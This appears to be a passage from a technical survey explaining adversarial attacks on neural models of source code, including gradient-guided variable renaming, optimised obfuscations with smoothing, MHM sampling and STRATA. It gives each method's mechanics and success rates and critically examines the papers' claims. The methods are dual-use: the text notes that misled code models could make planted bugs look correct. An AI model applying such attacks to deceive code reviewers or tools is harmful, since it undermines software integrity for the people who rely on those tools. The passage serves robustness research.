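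DAMP therefore takes the gradient with respect to the letters. Each position in the name has its own one-hot vector over the alphabet, and the gradient gives a first-order score for every letter at every position. In the toy example below, the variable is called `id`, the alphabet has four letters, and the numbers are predicted changes in the loss for the target.

| Letter | First position | Second position |
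|---|---|---|
| `i` | 0 (current) | +0.1 |
| `d` | −0.1 | 0 (current) |
| `x` | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| `q` | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The best first letter is `x` and the best second letter is `q`, so the attack would try `xq`, with a predicted change of −0.7. The prediction for a name is the sum of the predictions for its letters, so the eight scores in the table are enough to rank all sixteen two-letter names. For seven-letter names with 26 possible letters in each position, 182 scores are enough to rank about 8 billion names.

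Scoring each letter separately saves computation but is less accurate, because the convolutional network responds to combinations of neighbouring letters. The actual effect of `xq` may therefore differ from the sum of the scores for `x` and `q`, and the error can grow as more letters change at once.

The attack finds names such as `scsqbhj`, `chzuzb` and `ebwhajqa`. It can produce any string of letters, and the loss doesn't reward readable ones, whereas code2vec's vocabulary contained only names that had occurred in real code. Although these names look random, randomly chosen strings rarely changed either model's answer.

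### From `destination` to `scsqbhj`

In the main example of Yefet and colleagues, GGNN correctly fills a blank in the C# method `Equals` with the field `DestinationType`. DAMP then renames the local variable `destination`, in another method of the same code, to `scsqbhj`. After the change, GGNN fills the blank with `SourceType`, the attacker's chosen target.

The attack did not change `DestinationType` (the correct answer), `SourceType` (the target) or `Equals`. Yefet and colleagues barred DAMP from renaming the correct variable or the target throughout their experiment. Otherwise, an attacker could make a candidate look right or wrong by changing its name. Under this restriction, renaming can influence the choice only through the messages that pass between other parts of the program and the blank.

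One possible route is through the words that names share. Brockschmidt's version adds a node for each word that appears in several names and connects it to all of those names, so `destination` and `DestinationType` are only two edges apart if the network ignores capitalization. Renaming `destination` would also remove this link if the attack then rebuilds the graph. The gradient doesn't capture the effect of losing the link, because it describes only changes to the letters in a fixed graph.

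Taken together, the paper's six GGNN examples don't support the idea that the attack works by erasing a clue to the correct answer. Two rename a variable whose name resembles the correct answer (`destination` and `source`), three rename one whose name resembles the target (`setteril`, `requestedTypes` and `builder`), and one renames `context`, which resembles neither. In the three cases where the original name resembled the target, the model's prediction moved towards the target even though the attack had removed that name from the code.

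The renaming does not change what the program does, so it causes harm only if someone accepts the model's wrong suggestion or takes it as a sign that a planted bug is correct. In another example, DAMP renames `source` to `ebwhajqa`, and GGNN then predicts `DestinationType` instead of `SourceType` in a different method. The resulting line checks whether `SourceType` is generic but then tries to get the generic definition of `DestinationType`. It compiles but fails at run time whenever `SourceType` is generic and `DestinationType` is not.

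### What the attack achieved

Yefet and colleagues used the C# data of Allamanis and colleagues, which has about 220,000 examples with two to five candidates each. They attacked only test examples that the model had answered correctly. For targeted attacks, they picked the target at random from the candidates. All candidates have a suitable type, so every successful attack produces a wrong answer that compiles.

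DAMP followed only the best-scoring name in each round, with up to three rounds against GGNN and ten against GNN-FiLM. The baseline, CharBruteForce, replaced the letters at random with the same number of trials, so despite its name it tested only a handful of strings per example. The table shows robustness, the percentage of examples in which the attack failed.

| Model and attack | Robustness, non-targeted | Robustness, targeted |
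|---|---|---|
| GGNN, random letters | 96.24% | 97.84% |
| GGNN, DAMP | 57.99% | 69.00% |
| GNN-FiLM, random letters | 95.56% | 96.19% |
| GNN-FiLM, DAMP | 83.55% | 87.62% |

DAMP changed GGNN's answer in 42% of the examples and forced the chosen answer in 31%. With random letters, the rates were about 4% and 2%. The gradient accounts for most of the success here, unlike with code2vec, where random names alone changed two thirds of the predictions.

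Targeted attacks succeeded about three quarters as often as non-targeted ones on both networks. Rates this close are unsurprising with so few candidates, because when there are only two, any wrong prediction is also the targeted one.

The attack succeeded much less often against GNN-FiLM, at rates of 16% and 12%, even though it had more than three times as many rounds. Yefet and colleagues write that the attack needed ten rounds to come close to its success on the other models, but their table still shows a wide gap.

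The random baseline offers some evidence that GNN-FiLM really is less sensitive to names. Random letters changed its answer slightly more often than GGNN's (4.4% against 3.8%), but they had ten tries on GNN-FiLM and only three on GGNN, so each try was probably less effective. The gradient also seems a poorer guide on GNN-FiLM. In the non-targeted attack, DAMP succeeded 11 times as often as random letters on GGNN, but less than 4 times as often on GNN-FiLM. Some of GNN-FiLM's apparent robustness may therefore come from DAMP failing to find names that would have changed its answer.

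### Why code2vec was easier to attack

In non-targeted attacks, DAMP succeeded on 94% of code2vec's predictions, more than twice its rate on GGNN. Yefet and colleagues attribute this gap to code2vec having a shallower network, far more possible answers and far more parameters. They attribute the gap between the two graph networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, mainly to GNN-FiLM's message function. None of these explanations was tested separately, but the available figures support some better than others.

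The number of possible answers is the most plausible explanation for DAMP's higher success rate on code2vec than on GGNN. code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, so a small shift in its calculation can easily make a wrong name score higher than the right one. Having so many names should also make it harder to produce one particular name, and the gap between the models does shrink in targeted attacks. DAMP's average success rate in those attacks was 38.5% on code2vec and 31% on GGNN, and for four of the ten target labels it did worse on code2vec. Comparing examples with two, three, four and five candidates would have tested this explanation within a single model, but the paper gives only overall rates.

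Parameter counts are a less convincing explanation for how vulnerable each model is. code2vec has about 350 million parameters, GNN-FiLM about 11.5 million and GGNN about 1.6 million, yet GNN-FiLM is harder to attack than GGNN. Much of code2vec's total also comes from its large vocabulary. It stores 128 numbers for each of about 1.3 million names and other leaf values, which adds up to some 166 million parameters, and a single method uses only a small fraction of them.

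Ranking the models by depth at least gives the right order, since code2vec is the shallowest, GGNN has six rounds and GNN-FiLM has ten. But extra rounds also let a renamed variable influence more distant elements, which should give an attacker more opportunities. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

For the message function, Yefet and colleagues suggest that GNN-FiLM relies more on the program's structure, while GGNN "focuses mainly on the names". They base this partly on GNN-FiLM's better results in other tasks, but those tasks involve proteins and molecules, which have no variable names. On variable misuse, the two networks are almost equally accurate: in Brockschmidt's tests on projects also seen in training, GNN-FiLM scored 87.0% and GGNN 85.7%.

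An earlier experiment also casts doubt on the claim about names. When Allamanis and colleagues trained their GGNN without the text of names and other labels, accuracy on variable misuse fell only from 85.5% to 84.3%. When they removed the edges that describe how data and control flow through the program, accuracy fell to 55.3%. Names are therefore hardly necessary for the task, but a network trained with them may still come to depend on them. This was more likely in the attacked version, because it lacked the type information that the original received.

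The experiments also used different languages, Java for code2vec and C# for the graph networks. DAMP could rename any local variable in the method that code2vec was labelling. For the graph networks, it could not rename the correct variable or the target, and it often renamed a variable in another method. It tested up to six names per variable on code2vec, three on GGNN and ten on GNN-FiLM. Because these differences occurred together, we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed.

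Brockschmidt also released a network called R-GCN, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison. Its best version for variable misuse had ten rounds and vectors of 128 numbers, the same as GNN-FiLM's, and was about as accurate, at 87.2%. Its messages, however, depend only on the sender. Attacking both networks with the same number of trials would come close to isolating the effect of the message function. Training one architecture with six rounds and again with ten would do the same for depth.

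## Choosing the place and the token together: the optimised obfuscation attack

DAMP uses the gradient to choose a variable's new name, but the attacker must decide which variable to rename. Most programs have many other places to make an edit, and in an unimportant place even the best name may not change the model's prediction. In 2020, Goutham Ramakrishnan and colleagues extended the attack to more kinds of edit but picked the places at random. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, used the gradient to choose both the place and the token. They call the edits obfuscations, after the changes programmers make to hide how their code works.

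### Random places, calculated tokens

Srikant and colleagues used six of the eight kinds of edit that Ramakrishnan and colleagues had implemented. They left out inserting a `try`-`catch` block and unrolling a `while` loop once, because these edits had almost no effect on the model.

| Edit | What the attacker chooses |
|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | The new name |
| Rename a function parameter | The new name |
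| Rename an object's field | The new name |
| Replace `True` or `False` by a comparison | The token t in `t == t` or `t != t` |
| Insert a print statement | The text to print |
| Insert dead code behind an `if` | A token in the condition |

Each of these edits leaves a slot for a token from the vocabulary, so one method can handle them all. Renaming a field preserves the program's behaviour only if the attacker can also change the class definition, and Srikant and colleagues assume the attacker can. They also count inserting print statements as harmless, although it adds to the program's output.

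Ramakrishnan's attack picks the kinds of edit and then the places at random, and finally uses the gradient to find the tokens, much as DAMP does. One version edits a single site and another edits five. If a function has ten sites and only one of them can change the prediction, the one-site version misses it nine times out of ten and the five-site version misses it half the time.

Srikant and colleagues give an example in which the model correctly labels a Python function `set item`. Ramakrishnan's attack happened to pick the variable `name` and replaced it with `virtualname`, which did not change the prediction. When the optimiser also chose the place, it found an edit that did change the prediction, using the name `qisrc`.

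### Writing the edited program as a formula

Srikant and colleagues explain their method with a small program:

```
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

The function has five sites: the variables `b` and `r`, and three points where a print statement could go (before the first line of the body, between the two lines, and after the second). With these points marked I1, I2 and I3, the model's input has 12 positions. The name `foo` is missing because the model has to predict it.

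```
position:   1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9    10   11   12
token:      def  I1   b    =    0    I2   r    =    b    +    5    I3
z:          0    0    1    0    0    0    0    0    1    0    0    1
```

The vector z marks the positions to edit, here both occurrences of `b` and the last insertion point. For each position i there is also a one-hot vector u_i, which specifies the token to put there if z_i is 1. With `world` at positions 3 and 9 and `set` at position 12, the program becomes

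```
def foo():
    world = 0
    r = world + 5
    print("set")
```

and the model's prediction changes from `foo` to `delete`. In general, if P holds the one-hot vectors of the original program, the edited program is

```
P' = (1 − z) · P + z · u
```

where the multiplication works position by position. At position 3, z is 1, so `b` drops out and `world` takes its place. At position 4, z is 0, so the equals sign stays.

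The attacker looks for the z and u that mislead the model most while editing at most k sites. Trying every combination is impossible except in tiny cases. There are 15,504 ways to choose five sites from a function with 20, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, each choice has 10²⁰ possible token combinations.

### Whether k counts variables or occurrences

Srikant and colleagues write the edit budget as an upper limit, k, on the sum of z. In the example above, the attack edits only two sites, but the sum is 3 because `b` occurs twice. Under the constraint as written, k = 2 would rule out this edit, and k = 1 would rule out renaming any variable that occurs more than once.

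The rest of the paper instead defines k as the number of sites. It treats `b` as one site in the example, and it compares k = 1 and k = 5 with the versions of Ramakrishnan's attack that edit one and five sites. In the experiments, a variable therefore counts once toward k, however often it occurs. When k = 1 and the site is a variable, the budget is the same as DAMP's.

The formula also gives positions 3 and 9 separate token vectors that can differ, but using two different names for `b` would break the program. Using one z and one u per site, copied to all its positions, solves both problems. The gradient for a site is then the sum of the gradients at its positions, as in DAMP. The calculations below use this version, so z has five entries for `foo`.

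### From yes-or-no choices to fractions

Gradient steps can't work directly on entries that must be 0 or 1, so Srikant and colleagues let every entry take any value between 0 and 1, called a continuous relaxation. The entries of z must still sum to at most k, and those of each u_i to exactly 1. If z is 0.4 for `b`, and u is split evenly between `world` and `hello`, the model receives a blend of 0.6 `b`, 0.2 `world` and 0.2 `hello` wherever `b` occurs.

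The loss now has a derivative with respect to both the place and the token. Let ℓ be the loss that the attack minimises, and let G_i be its gradient with respect to the blended input at site i, summed over the site's positions. The chain rule gives

```
∂ℓ/∂z_i = G_i · (u_i − P_i)
∂ℓ/∂u_i = z_i · G_i
```

When u_i is one-hot, the first line is the first-order score for replacing the old token with the proposed one. The attack therefore scores a place by the token it currently proposes there, so a promising place can score poorly because of a poor token. In the second line, the token's gradient shrinks with z_i and vanishes when z_i is 0. Once the attack has ruled out a place, the gradient therefore gives no information about which token would have worked there.

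The attack is non-targeted, but Srikant and colleagues write it as minimising ℓ, the cross-entropy loss for the correct name. This would help the model predict that name unless an implementation reverses the sign. They note that the same formula would work with other losses, including targeted ones, but they report no targeted results.

### Taking a step and returning to the permitted range

The attack uses projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking image models. Each iteration takes a step against the gradient and then projects the result onto the constraints, meaning it moves to the nearest point that satisfies them. The budget involves only z, and each u_i has its own constraint, so the attack can project z and each u_i separately.

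Suppose that k is 2 and a gradient step on `foo` has produced the values in the middle column.

| Site | After the gradient step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| `b` | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| `r` | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| I1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| I2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| I3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Clipping every entry to between 0 and 1 would leave a sum of 2.6, which is over the budget of 2. The projection therefore subtracts the same amount, here 0.2, from every entry before clipping. If clipping alone had brought the sum to 2 or less, no subtraction would have been needed.

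The projection for a token vector is similar, but the vector's entries must add up to exactly 1. For example, if a step produces 0.8 for `world`, 0.4 for `set` and −0.1 for `hello`, subtracting 0.1 from each and replacing negative values with 0 gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the entries add up to less than 1, the projection adds to them instead. In both cases, bisection finds the right amount by testing the middle of an interval, checking whether the resulting sum is too high or too low, and keeping the half that contains the answer. Ten rounds shrink an interval of length 1 to less than a thousandth.

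Proposition 1 in the paper's appendix swaps the two solutions. It makes the entries of z add up to exactly 1 and applies the limit k to each token vector, but in the original problem the limit k applies to z and the entries of each token vector add up to exactly 1. The proof states both constraints correctly, so the mistake is in the printed result, not the method. In the example above, implementing the proposition as printed would give 0.75 for `b`, 0.25 for I3 and 0 for the rest, for any k.

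### Updating place and token together or in turn

Srikant and colleagues tried two ways of running these steps. Joint optimisation computes the gradients for z and u at the same point and updates both. Alternating optimisation updates z with u fixed, then updates u using the new z. Each alternating iteration needs about twice as much computation, but on the Python data with k = 5, the alternating version reached its best result in about three iterations, while the joint version needed nearly ten. By that count, the alternating version needs less computation overall.

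They argue that optimising place and token jointly tends to get stuck at poor solutions, and that alternating between the two explores the loss more aggressively. Even with alternation, the token update still depends on the choice of place, because a site with z_i = 0 gives no gradient for its token.

### Getting back to a real program

When the steps end, z and u usually still contain fractions, which don't correspond to any program. Srikant and colleagues treat the fractions as probabilities and draw a program at random, rather than keeping only entries above a threshold. With the projected values above, the draw always renames `b`, inserts a print statement at I3 in 60% of cases, and renames `r` in 30%. The new name for `b` is `world` in 70% of cases and `set` in 30%.

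The average number of sites selected in this example is exactly 2, but if each site is selected independently, about 23% of draws contain three or more sites and exceed the budget. An implementation has to reject or correct these draws.

The drawn program can also be worse for the attacker than the blend it came from, because the optimiser reduced the loss for an input that is part `b` and part `world`. The model may respond quite differently to a program that contains only one of them.

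### Smoothing a jagged loss

Srikant and colleagues plotted how the loss changes with the input around one sample program and found a surface full of small bumps. On such a surface, the gradient may give the slope of the nearest bump rather than the overall slope.

A made-up function with one variable shows how much difference this can make:

```
f(x) = −x + 0.005 · sin(1000x)
```

The ripple is never higher than 0.005, and overall f falls steadily as x grows. But the derivative of f ranges from −6 to +4 and is positive at about 44% of points, where a step against it would go the wrong way. Averaging the derivative over all shifts of x by up to 0.01 in either direction gives a value between −1.27 and −0.73, so it always has the right sign.

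The attack does something similar with the loss. It adds a small random vector to the relaxed input, computes the loss, and averages over several such vectors:

```
ℓ_smooth(z, u) = average of ℓ(z + μξ, u + μτ)
```

Here ξ and τ are random vectors of length at most 1, and μ is 0.01. Srikant and colleagues used ten samples, so the cancellation is rougher than it would be with a full average. They found that shifting u helped most, so they left z unshifted to save time.

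The random shifts are tiny because 0.01 limits the length of the whole vector. In a vector with 10,000 entries, a typical entry moves by only about 0.0001. The shifts' only purpose is to make the gradient steadier, and they require computing the loss ten times for each step.

One of the paper's examples is a Python method called `__call__`, which copies its arguments into an object's attributes. The model correctly predicts `call`.

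| Attack on one site | Edit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random place | `key` → `save` | `call` |
| Chosen place | `a` → `copies` | `call` |
| Chosen place, with smoothing | `a` → `datetime` | `create` |

Both optimised attacks chose the parameter `a`, but only the smoothed one found a name that changed the prediction.

### How the experiments counted success

Srikant and colleagues attacked sequence-to-sequence models, which read a function token by token and write its name word by word. They trained one on about 150,000 Python programs and another on about 700,000 Java programs, holding back a tenth of the data for testing. From the test data, they kept only functions whose full names the models predicted correctly, 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java. The Python model's F1 score on its full test data was only about 34, so it does much better on the selected functions than it usually does.

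The attack success rate is the share of correctly predicted words that become wrong. If the attack changes a correct prediction of `set item` to `get item`, one of the two words counts as a success. For ten functions with two-word names, a rate of 30% could therefore mean that three names are entirely wrong or that six are half wrong. These rates aren't directly comparable with DAMP's, which are based on whole predictions.

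| Success rate per word | Python, k = 1 | Python, k = 5 | Java, k = 1 | Java, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random place and token | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Baseline (Ramakrishnan) | 19.87% | 37.50% | 22.93% | 33.16% |
| Joint | 23.32% | 41.95% | 23.26% | 33.65% |
| Alternating | 23.16% | 43.53% | 25.95% | 33.41% |
| Joint with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% | 26.71% | 38.30% |
| Alternating with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% | 29.08% | 40.53% |

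The smoothed alternating attack did best in every column. With one site in Python, it succeeded on 30.25% of words, compared with 19.87% for the baseline. The 52% improvement reported in the abstract is the relative increase; the absolute increase is 10.4 percentage points. The relative increase was 38% for five sites in Python, and smaller in Java, at 27% and 22%.

The top row is hard to believe. Five random edits apparently did not change a single word in 5,100 functions, whereas random names had changed some predictions of every model that Yefet and colleagues attacked. A rate of exactly zero in both languages suggests a problem with this baseline, even though a sequence-to-sequence model may well be less sensitive to random names than code2vec. The comparison with Ramakrishnan's attack doesn't depend on the baseline.

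### How much the place matters

The alternating attack without smoothing uses the same algorithm as the baseline to find tokens, so the difference between the two measures how much choosing the place helps. For one site in Python, choosing the place adds 3.3 percentage points, and smoothing adds another 7.1. The table below gives the same calculation for the other settings.

| Gain in percentage points | Python, k = 1 | Python, k = 5 | Java, k = 1 | Java, k = 5 |
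|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the place | 3.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Adding smoothing | 7.1 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 7.1 |

Smoothing contributed more than choosing the place in every setting, although choosing the place was the paper's main idea. Smoothing acts on the token vectors, so a better search for tokens appears to matter more than a better choice of place. But Srikant and colleagues never combined smoothing with random places, so we can't tell how much of smoothing's gain depends on also choosing the place.

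The extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain from smoothing, because the alternating attack had already levelled off after about three iterations and more iterations didn't help the baseline either. But smoothing doesn't work equally well with both optimisers. For one site in Python, it added only 0.6 points to the joint version.

The evidence for alternating optimisation also comes largely from the smoothed results. Without smoothing, each version did better in two of the four columns, and two of the differences were less than 0.3 points, which could easily be chance with samples of this size.

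Srikant and colleagues also tested how much the attack relies on particular edits. Without print statements, the smoothed attack's success rate fell from 30.25% to 26.46% with one site, but only from 51.68% to 51.24% with five. They conclude that leaving out print statements makes no difference, which is true for five sites but not quite for one.

In another test, they trained a model on code in which placeholders replaced all variable and parameter names. The smoothed attack still succeeded on 31.43% of words with one site and 48.54% with five. So the model's vulnerability can't come only from associations with variable names that it learned in training. With five sites, choosing the place added only 0.3 points over the baseline on this model, as it did in Java.

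### What happens as the budget grows

Changing more sites raises the attack's success rate, but each additional site adds less. On the Python data, the smoothed alternating attack had a success rate of about 30% with one site, 52% with five and 60% with twenty. The second to fifth sites added about 5 points each on average, and the last fifteen added just over half a point each.

The success of Ramakrishnan's attack levels off later, after about ten sites. This is expected because it picks sites at random, and a larger budget is more likely to include the important ones. Choosing the sites makes no difference when the budget covers all of them, as a budget of five does in `foo`. This may explain why choosing them gained so little in Java at k = 5, if many of the functions had few sites, but the paper doesn't report how many they had. The smoothed attack did better than the baseline at every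 budget tested.

A later experiment with a weaker attack shows the same pattern. In *CLAWSAT*, Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) chose sites at random and found the tokens with Ramakrishnan's method. One of the models they attacked was ContraCode, which is trained to give similar vectors to different versions of the same program. Its F1 score for summarising Python functions was 36.3 without an attack, 29.0 after an edit to one site and 25.1 after edits to five. Editing one site therefore lowered the score by 7.3 points, and editing four more lowered it by only another 3.9.

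Jia and colleagues also found that the attack affected an LSTM, a network that reads tokens one after another, more than a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. On the same task, an attack on one site reduced the F1 score of the LSTM from 33.3 to 26.2 and that of the transformer from 32.6 to 30.1. Either the transformer depends less on any single token, or the gradient is less reliable for finding the tokens that would mislead it.

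## When the gradient points to the wrong edit, and searches that do without it

DAMP and the optimised obfuscation attack pick edits by using the gradient to estimate how the loss will change. This estimate is reliable only for small changes to the model's input, and replacing a name is a large one, so it can rank a useless edit above one that would have worked. Testing several candidates on the model corrects some of these mistakes. Other attacks search without the gradient, using random sampling, token statistics or features borrowed from other programs.

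### A straight line through a curved loss

Suppose the model's input is a single number x, the loss is L(x) = (x − 1)², and the current name sits at x = 0. The loss there is 1 and its derivative is −2. Two other names are available, at x = 1 and x = 3. The first-order score multiplies the derivative by the length of the jump:

| Candidate | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
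| 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | +3 | 4 |

The score ranks candidate 3 above candidate 1, even though candidate 3 quadruples the loss and candidate 1 brings it to zero. The derivative gives the right direction, since the loss falls as x starts to rise, but the loss stops falling at x = 1 and the jump to 3 overshoots that point.

For a jump of length d, the actual change in this example is −2d + d², and the score leaves out the d². The same happens with embeddings. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, replacing name a by name w changes the loss by

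```
(e_w − e_a) · g  +  ½ (e_w − e_a)ᵀ H (e_w − e_a)  +  higher-order terms
```

The first term is the score. Doubling the length of a jump in a given direction doubles the score but roughly quadruples the second term. An attack that ranks the whole vocabulary by score, as DAMP does, therefore tends to favour long jumps, for which the score is least reliable.

### Testing a shortlist, and its cost

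In the example, the attacker can correct the mistake by running the model once on each candidate, measuring losses of 4 and 0, and keeping candidate 1. With this check, the score only has to be accurate enough to put a good name on the shortlist.

A shortlist can still be too short to include the best candidate. With a third candidate at x = 4, the candidates at x = 4, 3 and 1 score −8, −6 and −2, so a shortlist of two leaves out candidate 1. Both candidates on the shortlist raise the loss, to 9 and 4. A second round can find candidate 1. At x = 3 the derivative is +4, so the predicted change for moving to candidate 1 is −8, and only the original name scores better. DAMP's second round can correct a poor first choice in the same way.

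These tests offset some of the computation that the gradient saves. By a common estimate, computing a gradient takes about as much work as three ordinary runs, so DAMP's limit of three gradients and six tests per variable on code2vec amounts to about 15 runs. An attacker who tests 50 names at each of 20 sites needs 1,000 runs for a single round, as many as some attacks that use no gradient.

### Edits that interact and blends that match no name

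Adding the scores of separate edits can also mislead, even when each score correctly predicts that its edit alone would help. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the loss (x + y − 1)², where x and y are both 0 and either can be changed to 1. Changing one lowers the loss from 1 to 0. The summed scores predict twice the benefit from changing both, but doing so leaves the loss at 1.

The reverse case is harder to detect. If the loss is 1 − xy, both derivatives are zero at the starting point, and changing x or y alone has no effect, but changing both brings the loss to 0. Neither the gradient nor a search that tests one edit at a time gives any reason to try this pair.

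Relaxing the choice of token adds another source of error, because the optimiser can settle on a blend of names that can't appear in a program. If the loss is (x − 1)² and the only names are at 0 and 2, an equal blend of the two is at x = 1 and has a loss of 0. The optimiser therefore finds a perfect attack, but each real name has a loss of 1. The smoothing that Srikant and colleagues added doesn't help, because it averages the loss over tiny shifts, while this error comes from the large jump from the blend to a real name.

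### Edits with no useful gradient

A gradient needs a number that can change gradually, such as the weight of a new name or of an inserted print statement.

Swapping two statements offers nothing similar. In `a = 1; b = 2;`, a swap replaces four tokens at once. An attacker could add up the four first-order scores, but the sum would leave out how the replacements interact. Halfway through the swap, each affected position would hold an equal mixture of two tokens, which resembles neither order of the statements. In a graph network, the swap also removes some edges and creates others. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop also changes the number of tokens.

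The attacker therefore has to write out each edited program and run the model on it. Six independent statements already have 720 possible orders, so testing every order soon becomes impractical as the number of statements grows.

### Why failure proves nothing

With a non-convex loss, the attacker also can't rely on the scores to decide when to stop. A convex loss, such as (x − 1)², never falls below its tangent line, so an edit can't lower it by more than the gradient predicts. If no candidate has a negative score, no candidate lowers the loss and the attacker can stop. Even with a convex loss, the best-scoring candidate may be the wrong choice, as the first example shows.

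A neural network's loss isn't convex, so a name with a bad score may still be the best available. Suppose the loss is L(x) = 1 + sin x and the current name is at x = 0, where the derivative is +1. The score for a candidate at x = 4.7 predicts that the loss will rise by 4.7, but it actually falls from 1 to almost zero. A failed gradient search doesn't prove that no successful edit exists, and a model that withstands one may still be easy to attack by other means.

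### Sampling renamings: MHM

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, considered gradients hard to use on source code because programs are discrete. Their attack, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), adapts a standard method for drawing random samples. In each round it picks one of the variables or functions that the program defines, picks a new name at random from the vocabulary, and runs the model on the renamed program. It then accepts the renaming with probability

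```
min(1, (1 − p_new) / (1 − p_old))
```

where p is the model's probability for the correct label. If p_old is 0.98 and the renaming lowers it to 0.90, the ratio is 5 and MHM always accepts. If the renaming raises it to 0.99, the ratio is 0.5 and MHM accepts half the time. Renamings that make no difference have a ratio of 1, so MHM keeps them too, which allows it to reach pairs of edits that only work together.

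Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on two classifiers that read a C or C++ program and predict which of 104 programming exercises it solves. One was an LSTM with 92.9% accuracy, and the other was ASTNN, a network that reads syntax trees, with 98.2% accuracy. On 1,000 correctly classified programs per model, MHM changed the prediction for 71.3% with the LSTM and 92.1% with ASTNN. One successful edit renamed `sushu`, Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`. *Security of Language Models for Code* gives lower success rates, 46.4% and 54.7%, but Zhang and colleagues measured those after retraining the models to resist the attack.

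Zhang and colleagues compared MHM only with a genetic algorithm designed for English sentences, which they ran without the rules of the programming language. It misled the LSTM for 92.5% of the programs, more often than MHM did, but only 11.1% of its successful outputs were valid code, so its success rate was 10.3%. The comparison shows the value of consistent renaming, which any attack on code can adopt, but gives little evidence about whether MHM's sampling helps.

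A better control would have been random renaming with the same number of model runs but without the acceptance rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and they don't report how many rounds MHM ran. MHM also doesn't limit the number of edits, so it can rename every identifier in a program if the search lasts long enough.

*Security of Language Models for Code* describes a direct comparison between MHM and CARROT, a search that uses gradients to guide token replacement. CARROT reduced the performance of its victim models by 87.2% on average, and MHM reduced it by 75.5%.

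### Long vectors instead of gradients: STRATA

STRATA, the attack by Springer and colleagues, can choose a name without running the model. It attacks code2seq, a relative of code2vec that generates a method's name word by word. code2seq splits a variable's name into words and adds up the embeddings of the first five. The longer the resulting vector, the more the name can disturb the prediction.

Springer and colleagues found that the length of a word's embedding rises with the word's frequency in the training data, except among the most frequent words, whose embeddings are short. The embeddings of very rare words hardly change from their random starting values during training, and very common words carry little information about any particular method. STRATA picks a local variable at random and renames it to a word with one of the longest embeddings, repeated five times, which makes the resulting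 vector five times as long. An attacker who can't see the embeddings draws from the most frequent words instead.

STRATA uses embedding length, which is one factor in the first-order score, and ignores the angle between the embedding and the gradient. The score's dot product e_w · g equals the length of e_w times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between them, so a gradient attack also favours long embeddings.

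The table gives the F1 score of a code2seq model trained on Java-large, which was 60.8 before the attack.

| New name | Any word | Longest embeddings | Most frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 53.6 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| Five words drawn separately | 54.7 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| One word, five times | 48.8 | 36.0 | 38.8 |

For one-word names, choosing a word with a long embedding vector worked no better than choosing one at random. It helped slightly on models trained on other data, by 3.5 points on a medium-sized Java dataset and 2.5 on Python. STRATA has a large effect only when it also repeats the chosen word, which produces a name five words long.

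Springer and colleagues compared STRATA with the gradient attack that Srikant's baseline builds on, from *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and Wang, 2020). They took the attack's F1 scores from that paper and trained their own code2seq model on the same data.

| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, rename a variable | 41.4 | 38.9 | 93.9% |
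| Gradient, insert `try`-`catch` | 41.4 | 33.6 | 81.2% |
| Gradient, insert a print statement | 41.4 | 31.2 | 75.3% |
| Gradient, worst-case edit | 41.4 | 24.6 | 59.4% |
| STRATA, longest embeddings | 42.5 | 31.6 | 74.4% |
| STRATA, most frequent words | 42.5 | 32.8 | 77.2% |

STRATA concludes that its attack beats every gradient attack except the worst-case edit. But only the version with the longest embeddings beats the print-statement attack, and only when the drop in F1 is measured as a share of the starting score. Its F1 score after the attack is slightly higher than the print statement's, which means a slightly weaker attack, but the gap is too small to mean much between two separately trained models. The black-box version loses to the print statement by either measure.

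STRATA's clear advantage over gradient-based renaming also depends on its five-word names. In another test on the same training data, its one-word names with the longest embeddings left 98% of the F1 score (36.2 out of 36.9), and one-word names chosen for their frequency didn't lower it at all. The gradient attack, which also uses a single token, left 93.9%.

Springer and colleagues also attacked the same model with both methods. Gradient-based token replacement lowered its F1 score from 36.3 to 24.3, and STRATA lowered it to 21.2. They then attacked a version that its developers had trained to resist the gradient attack. The gradient attack lowered this version's score only from 36.7 to 34.2, but STRATA lowered it to 24.0. This version was therefore still vulnerable to many names that the gradient search no longer found.

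STRATA's greatest advantage is speed. After less than five minutes of preparation, it produced 20,000 adversarial programs within seconds on a machine without a graphics processor, whereas the gradient attack took several hours. But Springer and colleagues chose the cut-offs for "longest" and "most frequent" by trying many values and keeping the one that lowered the F1 score most, apparently on the same test programs they used for the results. This favours STRATA a little, and an attacker who tunes the cut-off this way must run the victim model many times. Cut-offs and words taken from another model also work. With words from a model trained on a smaller Java dataset, STRATA lowered the Java-large model's F1 score to 37.3, compared with 35.8 using the Java-large model's own words.

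For a targeted attack, STRATA renames the variable to the target word repeated five times. The attack succeeds if the predicted method name contains that word anywhere, which is an easier goal than DAMP's exact label. On the Java-large model, this worked in 37.1% of cases for words with long embeddings but in only 3.9% for words drawn from the whole vocabulary. The attacker can therefore force some words, such as `redaction`, which worked in 70.5% of cases, but rarely succeeds with most others.

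### Features from other programs: the attack of Gao, Wang and Wang

An attacker can also look for useful edits in programs that already have the wanted label. *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code* (Gao, Wang and Wang, 2023), presented at PLDI, a programming languages conference, describes an attack of this kind. It defines a discrete adversarial example as the result of a program transformation that preserves behaviour. The attack therefore starts from a set of legal edits, whereas DAMP takes a gradient step and then turns it into a legal edit.

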